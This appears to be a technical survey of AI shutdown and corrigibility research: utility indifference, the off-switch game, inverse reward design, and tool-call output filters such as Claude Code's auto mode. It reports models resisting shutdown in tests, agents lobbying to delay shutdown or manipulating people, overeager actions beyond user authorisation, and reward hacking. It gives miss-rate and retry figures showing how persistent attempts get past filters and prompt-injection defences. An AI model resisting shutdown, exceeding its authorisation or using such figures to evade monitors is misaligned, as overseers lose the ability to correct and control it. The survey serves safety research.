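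*A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one the player keeps. The casino has promised to top up the blue box to match the red one, so the player puts everything in the red box. The blue box stands for shutdown, and the agent likewise puts no effort into preparing for it. An agent coordinating a fleet of drones, for example, won't give up any of its normal work to make sure they could land safely if someone pressed the shutdown button.

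The same difficulty arises with successors. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command takes a little extra time, which lowers U_N. The feature is useful only after the shutdown button is pressed, and the correction cancels that benefit, so the agent leaves the feature out. It does so however little time this saves and however low U_S is when the machines keep running.

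The correction also distorts how the agent treats its own beliefs. Before the agent observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. E[U_N | no press] is then 10, and the correction raises the shutdown case to 10 as well. Building the arm therefore doubles the agent's expected score without making heads any more likely.

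A coding agent with this goal would benefit from getting itself switched off whenever it couldn't fix a bug. Soares and colleagues warn of worse cases, in which an agent takes wild gambles and arranges to be stopped after all but the best results. They thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix this problem. They thought it would be harder to give the agent a reason to preserve people's ability to shut it down, because the balancing itself removes that reason.

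### What this implies for containment through reward

Keeping a shutdown button working takes resources before a press and brings a benefit only afterwards. A reward that makes the agent ignore the possibility of a press therefore can't also make it maintain the button. The programmers would need to add another reward term and decide how much ordinary work the agent should sacrifice for maintenance. Soares and colleagues point out that preserving the button "at all costs" would be a poor choice, since the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

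The more practical conclusion is that people should maintain the shutdown mechanism themselves and keep it out of the agent's reach. If the coding agent runs in a virtual machine, an operator can stop the machine from outside, whatever the agent's reward. The reward then only has to avoid giving the agent a reason to interfere with the shutdown.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and is stopped only by outside limits, because a more intelligent agent might find a way around limits that looked solid. They similarly object to penalties for deception, because a penalty leaves the agent looking for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. This is a good argument against relying entirely on limits, but a weaker one against using them while nobody knows how to remove the underlying motive.

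Even a flawless formula for U would leave two gaps. First, somebody has to define shutdown. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by stopping at once, but dismantling what it has built could keep it running for days. Second, these theorems describe an agent that maximises a goal exactly as written, whereas a language model trained on a reward may learn something else. Indifference achieved through training would still be a behavioural safeguard.

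### Holtman's repairs

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tried to repair the correction and tested his designs on a simulated agent with perfect foresight. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, people press it after step six.

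The uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman could stop this by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

His correction calculates the compensation from the situation at the moment the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing from the coin trick. Once the coin has landed tails, carrying on is worth nothing, so the compensation for stopping is also nothing. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, no matter how effective its lobbying could have been.

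That agent still neglected upkeep. In another simulation, a fault was going to stop electric car production at step ten, and the agent could prevent it by giving up one car. It didn't, and after the fault it stood idle. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent's prospects under the shutdown goal fall below a set minimum. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car to prevent the fault. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

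Holtman concludes that his design meets all five requirements and a sixth, that the agent maintains the equipment it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. His proofs, however, depend on conditions in the world as well as in the agent, including that disabling the button leaves the agent worse off. When pressing or disabling the button raised production by just 1%, the agent did one or the other. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had found a similar weakness in a simple form of indifference, which could give an agent a reason to avoid situations where someone could press the button.

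Holtman's answer to this is partly physical. A remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit normal operation, and if the messages stopped, the agent's hardware would act as if the shutdown button had been pressed. To keep running against people's wishes, the agent would then have to break the encryption or attack the centre, which good security can make very difficult. The reward correction therefore works best when a control in the agent's environment supports it.

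Successors remain the main weakness. The penalty stops the agent from building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars, but not one that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. In such cases, Holtman expects that a capable agent will usually want to keep control of its sub-agents anyway. That is plausible, but the correction was meant to make such assumptions about the agent's motives unnecessary.

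### Preferences that don't compare long runs with short ones

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took a different approach. He proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the expected results without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the expected results with one. Thorstad (2026) sets out the assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences.

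Thornley proposes removing the preference instead of balancing it. The agent may prefer one way of spending five steps to another, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. This differs from indifference, because if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding 0.1 to the value of one makes the agent prefer it. An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths still has none if the value of the longer run rises from 10 to 100, so nobody needs to calculate an exact compensation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends incomplete preferences, in a model where the agent tries to satisfy human preferences.

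In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. The agents collected coins and could press a button that extended the run. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each available length:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the run and the sum covers every possible length l. With two lengths, the maximum is 1, when each has probability one half. They also measured usefulness, the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

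Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent extends the run and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect. Cullen and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so it would be small if people already controlled that, and large if the agent had to judge for itself when to continue.

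Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows dangerous agents would resist shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes may treat a request to stop as evidence that something is wrong, which is the idea behind Hadfield-Menell's off-switch game. It may also object to disobedience itself, contrary to the theorem's assumption that tampering matters only for its results. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. The objection shows that the theorem doesn't prove danger, but developers would still have to train an agent to care in this way and check that it does.

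*Absolutist AI* (2023) doesn't use balancing. Its agent may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it has duties not to interfere and to comply, and it doesn't trade these off against its goals. These duties resemble the side-constraints that Leike and colleagues recommend. Like those constraints, they are a behavioural safeguard if the agent has to learn them.

### Making shutdown the primary goal

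A third group of proposals gives the agent the goal of being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) credits Martin and co-authors with an early version from 2016. In that version, every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, so an agent that knows its environment and chooses optimally heads for shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) presents such a goal as a tripwire, since an agent that worked out how to escape human control would use that ability to turn itself off.

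Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops this into a design with two nested sandboxes. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is the useful task. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. The designers make the inner sandbox just strong enough that only a worryingly capable agent could get out, and the outer one as strong as they can. A weak agent works on the task because it can't reach the button, while a dangerously capable one reaches the button and shuts down.

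Conitzer offers an informal proof that this prevents anyone from creating a dangerous AI, but he calls its assumptions strong. The proof assumes that every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI at that level before building a more capable one. That AI must then press the button immediately, and people must respond by not building anything stronger. The last assumption may be the least realistic, since a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

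The main objection to giving an agent the goal of being shut down comes from Soares and colleagues' result about rewarding shutdown too highly. An agent whose goal is to be shut down, but which can't reach the button, has an incentive to manipulate or frighten people into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it seems. Conitzer proposes ensuring that any agent able to manipulate people also has an easier way to reach the button. That works only if the designers have foreseen every dangerous ability, including ones that no earlier system had.

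Conitzer also notes that current language models may not pursue a stated goal so straightforwardly. A model trained to complete every task might finish the secondary task before shutting down, even if its instructions put shutdown first.

Tests on language models since 2025 have produced disputed results. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors tested thirteen models and found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. They also found that an instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer, which suggests that much of it came from confusion about which instruction took priority rather than from a drive to keep running.

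## Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: uncertainty about the reward as a reason to defer

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown, but it gives the agent no reason to value the shutdown button. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors asked whether an agent would have such a reason if it worked for a person without knowing exactly what the person wanted. If the person stops this agent, that probably prevents it from doing something the person would dislike. The agent's goal is to serve the person, so it benefits from leaving the button working.

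### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action that is worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. The person knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U's possible values. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the person.

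If the robot acts, it expects E[U], the average of U over that distribution. If it switches off, it gets 0. Without asking, the best it can do is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a rational person, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

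E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a folder that looks unused. With probability 0.6 the deletion is helpful and worth +10, and with probability 0.4 the folder matters and deleting it is worth −10. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the agent defers, the person blocks the harmful deletion, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting yields, which equals the average loss the person prevents.

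This gain depends on the person having a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would yield half of 2, so the agent would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors see this as the main way their approach differs from indifference, which treats a press as an event to balance out rather than as information about U.

### When the person makes mistakes

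People sometimes stop useful actions and allow harmful ones. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting yields 2, so the agent should bypass the person once e exceeds 0.4.

The agent's confidence matters just as much. If p is its probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −10, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring to a person with error rate e yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p, the agent's estimate of the chance that acting is a mistake.

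| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking a human, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. That is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But an overconfident agent would treat a competent adult the same way.

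The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose the folder is unused with probability 0.99, but deleting it if it is in use would mean a loss of 500. Acting then has an expected value of 4.9, and deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 9.9. The agent should ask anyone with an error rate below about 34%, even though it is 99% sure the folder is unused. A confident agent can therefore still have a good reason to defer, provided it recognises how bad a mistake would be.

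Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any belief about U and to error rates that differ between good and bad actions. The difference in error rates matters because real approvers err mostly in one direction. Claude Code's users, for instance, approved the great majority of permission requests. A person who approves everything lets through the bad actions along with the good ones, so deferring yields 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting alone. The agent then gains nothing by asking, and if asking has any drawback, acting alone is better.

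The original game assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 the original game's main results depend on this assumption. In the folder example, asking even a perfect judge is worthwhile only if asking itself subtracts less than 4 from the payoff.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors simulated a robot serving customers with varied tastes and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designers might add more uncertainty to secure deference, but in the simulation this made the robot less useful even as it strengthened its incentive to wait. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A coding agent with no idea what its user wants could ask permission for every edit, but it couldn't tell which edits to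 propose.

They also note a more serious limitation. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Language-model agents usually have other sources, such as files, messages and the results of earlier actions.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

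The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a way to derive that uncertainty from the reward the designer wrote. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive through it if it takes the reward literally. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, because they contained no lava. The robot should therefore conclude that it cannot tell from the written reward whether Alice minds lava.

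The formal version assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in the situations they are thinking about:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × V(r̃, r*))

Here r* is the true reward and r̃ is the written one. V is the average true reward that a robot following r̃ would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. If two candidates are equally likely to begin with and lead to the same behaviour in training, the robot can't use the written reward to tell them apart.

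But uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the evidence leaves lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward treats lava as harmless. In the off-switch game, uncertainty changed the robot's behaviour because the robot could learn from the person before acting. In the lava example it has nobody to ask, so the researchers made it cautious by having it sample possible true rewards and choose the route that did best if the worst of them was correct.

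They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their area. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In one version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava that the designer had not considered. Another version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally might head for those cells, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

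The cautious robot reliably avoided these problems in the simple versions. In a harder version, the robot couldn't see terrain types, only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. It still avoided lava as long as the written reward was a direct function of those numbers. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

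The same reasoning would apply to a coding agent rewarded for passing tests. Its developers chose that reward because they were thinking of cases where the agent changes only the program. In those cases, "make the tests pass" and "fix the bug" lead to much the same behaviour. The reward therefore doesn't settle whether the agent may change the tests, so a cautious agent would leave them alone or ask.

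The method is far from usable at that scale. It must compute how a robot would behave under many candidate rewards, which is slow even on a small map. It also works only if the candidates include something close to the true reward and the designer's errors follow a simple pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential. A later method, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This reduces the designers' work, but the agent still learns only about situations they thought to include.

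### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that these omissions are more than carelessness. They compare a reward to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but hardly anyone can write one. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties often prefer to settle details when they know more. Reward designers have much the same difficulties. They overlook side effects, have limited time, don't know how to make a machine learn some goals, and plan to revise the reward later.

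Incomplete contracts nevertheless work fairly well. Suppose a company rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker will walk around it, even if the contract doesn't cover vases either. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, so a worker who breaks the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

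The implied terms also vary with the circumstances. If the boxes held medical equipment for injured patients, most people would forgive a broken vase. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" would therefore not adequately replace these terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need norms from outside the reward. The AI would have to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in a given context and count those judgements against the actions.

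They also draw on a result by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom about jobs that are only partly measurable. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent, since passing tests is easy to measure but writing code that others can maintain is not. A stronger reward for passing tests could make the agent's work worse overall, even if the tests contain no mistakes.

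The comparison with contracts is less reassuring about enforcement. Courts and employers can penalise a worker who doesn't care about the norms, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties seem difficult to apply to an AI. They look instead to something like guilt, which people learn to feel even when nobody punishes them and which would be a behavioural safeguard in an AI. A language model trained on a lot of human writing can probably predict that people will object to a broken vase, but it also has to give that prediction enough weight. Knowing a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it, since models have continued to hack their rewards when the prompt told them not to.

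### If the agent's beliefs are wrong

Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the off-switch result fails in the cases where people most need a switch. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, it loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases can contribute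 at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey. The faulty robot may correctly infer the person's preferences from the order but still convert them into the wrong number. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. The loss returns if the robot finds a route to its goal that avoids the places where the shutdown button works.

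One reply is to have the robot test its own model. Milli and co-authors propose that the robot obey for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model predicted the person's orders accurately. Otherwise it always defers. Carey answers that some errors would pass this test. If a bug makes the robot confuse a good action with a bad one, it will record the same action whichever one the person orders. Its predictions will therefore appear perfect, and it will then carry out the bad action.

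Carey's example doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. But a shutdown button is meant for when something has gone wrong, and those beliefs may well be what is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system. He thinks researchers could describe such a design within the CIRL framework, although the robot would also need a reason not to remove or damage the module. The module is therefore the more important safeguard, and uncertainty about the reward helps to protect it.

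Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two other assumptions. An agent might not value learning, and then the information in the person's decision gives it no reason to wait. An agent that does value learning might still not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

### If the person sees less than the agent

The person in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision, but an agent that has read thousands of files will often know things its user doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that an agent may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

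In their example, a person wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. The agent has code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
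| Person runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. These replies give an overall average of 1. If the agent instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, and the person replies as before, the four cases are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5. The average rises to 1.75, so the person is better off even though the agent bypasses them in half of the cases.

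Always deferring is among the best policies if the person knows everything the agent knows, and the agent never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks a person who can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best policy is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking. Letting the agent send short messages can also make it defer less. Communication guarantees that always deferring is among the best policies only if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, and a user who glances at a permission request takes in far less than that.

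Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt reach a related result in *Human Control* (2023). They prove that, under four conditions, a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. One condition is that the agent knows what the person has observed.

In the file example, bypassing the person does no harm, because the agent has the right goal and accurate beliefs. An agent with Carey's sign error could reason the same way and reach a disastrous conclusion. The person can't easily tell these agents apart, because both act on information the person doesn't have.

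### Whether language models have this uncertainty

These results all describe an agent that assigns probabilities to what a person might want and revises them as it learns. Language models usually aren't trained to do this. A reward model typically gives each answer a single score, and *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that such scores leave out the uncertainty that comes from limited human feedback. According to *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), single scores make the language model being trained treat all reward signals as equally reliable.

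Researchers have built reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes Bayesian versions, which learn a range of plausible parameters instead of one setting, and presents them as a defence against reward hacking. But developers use the reward model during training, so its uncertainty estimates don't give the finished agent beliefs about its user that it can consult before deleting a folder.

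Ordinary reward models may even discourage expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several and found that all of them scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with uncertainty. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included a hedge. The researchers reduced this bias considerably. The test concerned doubt about facts rather than about what people want, so it is only indirect evidence about deference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves reasoning about uncertain rewards, and knowing when to consult a person, to future research.

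A language-model agent may still ask before it deletes a folder, because such questions earned approval in training. This may work as well as real uncertainty about the reward in familiar situations, but the off-switch theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask in unfamiliar ones. Behavioural tests can't easily show why an agent asks for permission. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model's preference for continuing to run doesn't show that it is motivated by self-preservation, and a preference for stopping is no better evidence of uncertainty.

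Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strategic AI's willingness to seek human input might indicate how well its goals match the designer's, since a badly aligned agent loses more from being corrected than a well-aligned one does. They add that counting the requests would not be enough, because a badly aligned agent could ask often about matters on which it expects agreement and act alone on the rest.

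## Output filtering: checking what an agent produces before it takes effect

An output filter checks every output of a given kind, whether or not the agent is uncertain about it, so review doesn't depend on the agent requesting it.

### Rules, classifiers and judging models

A filter is a function of an output x and some context c:

F(x, c) = allow or block

For the coding agent, x might be a shell command and c the user's request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition, in which the filter passes any output in a set of permissible outputs and replaces any other with something harmless, such as a refusal. The paper distinguishes syntactic rules, which depend only on the form of the text, from semantic rules, which depend on its meaning. For example, "contains no word from this list" is a syntactic rule, and "deletes nothing the user needs" is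 a semantic one.

The simplest filters use fixed rules, which are fast and predictable but catch only what their author foresaw. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score how harmful an output looks, and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but blocks more harmless ones. A judging model is a general language model that receives a written policy and decides whether an output breaks it. It can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it is slower, and text in its input can mislead it.

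Filtering tool calls is harder than filtering text. The harm in text usually comes from its content, which a filter can read, but whether a tool call does harm may depend on what the user authorised, who owns a server or what is in a folder. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears old build files. In one project it deletes only temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file inside each project defines what the command does. A filter that receives only the request and the command has the same input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

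### A working filter on tool calls

In Claude Code's auto mode, a judging model replaces the person who would otherwise approve actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because the user can review them later in the project's history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judging model. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it runs again on the same material, this time writing out its reasoning, and the second verdict replaces the first.

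The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Withholding the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action, and withholding the results keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the judge directly. But when the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic also tried withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

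When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry rather than a failed task. The refusals also record what the agent attempted, which a log of completed actions would omit.

Developers can change a filter without retraining the agent. Auto mode's policy, for example, has editable sections for trusted systems, forbidden kinds of action and exceptions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar method for trained classifiers. Developers write down which content is harmful and which is permissible, then use that document to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the document and retrain the classifiers.

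A filter also doesn't need a list of everything the agent may do, so the coding agent can start using a new testing tool without anyone listing it first. A sandbox, by contrast, may need new settings for each new capability.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 105 harmless actions blocked for each harmful one, even though both error rates look low.

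In general, if harmful actions make up a share h of the total, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then the share of blocked actions that are really harmful is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

which is just under 1% here. The false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate when harm is rare, as a comparison of three filters on the same million actions shows:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
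|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 48 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1 |

The middle row uses the rates Anthropic published for auto mode in May 2026. The frequency of harmful actions is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one action in 100 were harmful, perhaps because someone was attacking the agent, the first filter would block only about one harmless action for each harmful one. The calculation also assumes that the filter performs as well in use as it did in testing.

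False alarms add up over a long task. If each of 200 checked calls has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the agent has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. It is therefore important for the filter to return a reason to the agent instead of ending the session.

### When the agent keeps trying

If a filter misses a share m of harmful attempts and the agent makes n attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

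1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With auto mode's miss rate of about 17%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing, that the attempts are independent, and that nothing stops the agent along the way. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. An agent that repeats the same command will probably get the same verdict, so it is less likely to succeed than the formula suggests, while an agent that adapts to each refusal may do better. Auto mode also stops after three consecutive blocks, and three attempts would give a 43% chance.

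Prompt injection attacks are also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. These figures, which Anthropic published in May 2026, measure the model's own resistance rather than a filter's.

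*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the same formula to a monitor that covers 99% of an agent's routes to the outside world. After 100 actions, there is a 63% chance that the monitor has missed at least one. But most uncovered actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 17% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 actions is about 1.7%. This estimate applies to an agent that makes occasional mistakes. The 84% figure applies to one that keeps attempting something harmful, whether because of its own goals or because an attacker has hijacked it.

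### How well filters on tool calls perform

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured the false alarm rate on real tool calls by its employees. It measured the 17% miss rate on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The third set contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

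Much of the miss rate comes from the judging model's second check. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

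Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how precisely each request named its target, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and 70.3% of those that reached its judging model, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Those figures imply that earlier rules let through 51 of the 115 missed actions before they reached the model, so a better model would not have caught them.

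Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more favourable results from August. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of these commands, while the testers blocked 143.

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
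| Anthropic, overeager actions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

The miss rates vary so much mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. Recognising a blatantly destructive command is much easier than judging whether a vague request covers a particular deletion. Developers can't use either extreme to predict the miss rate in ordinary work, where nobody knows how often vague requests lead to unauthorised actions.

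Anthropic has also improved the filter without changing the agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Apollo had withheld.

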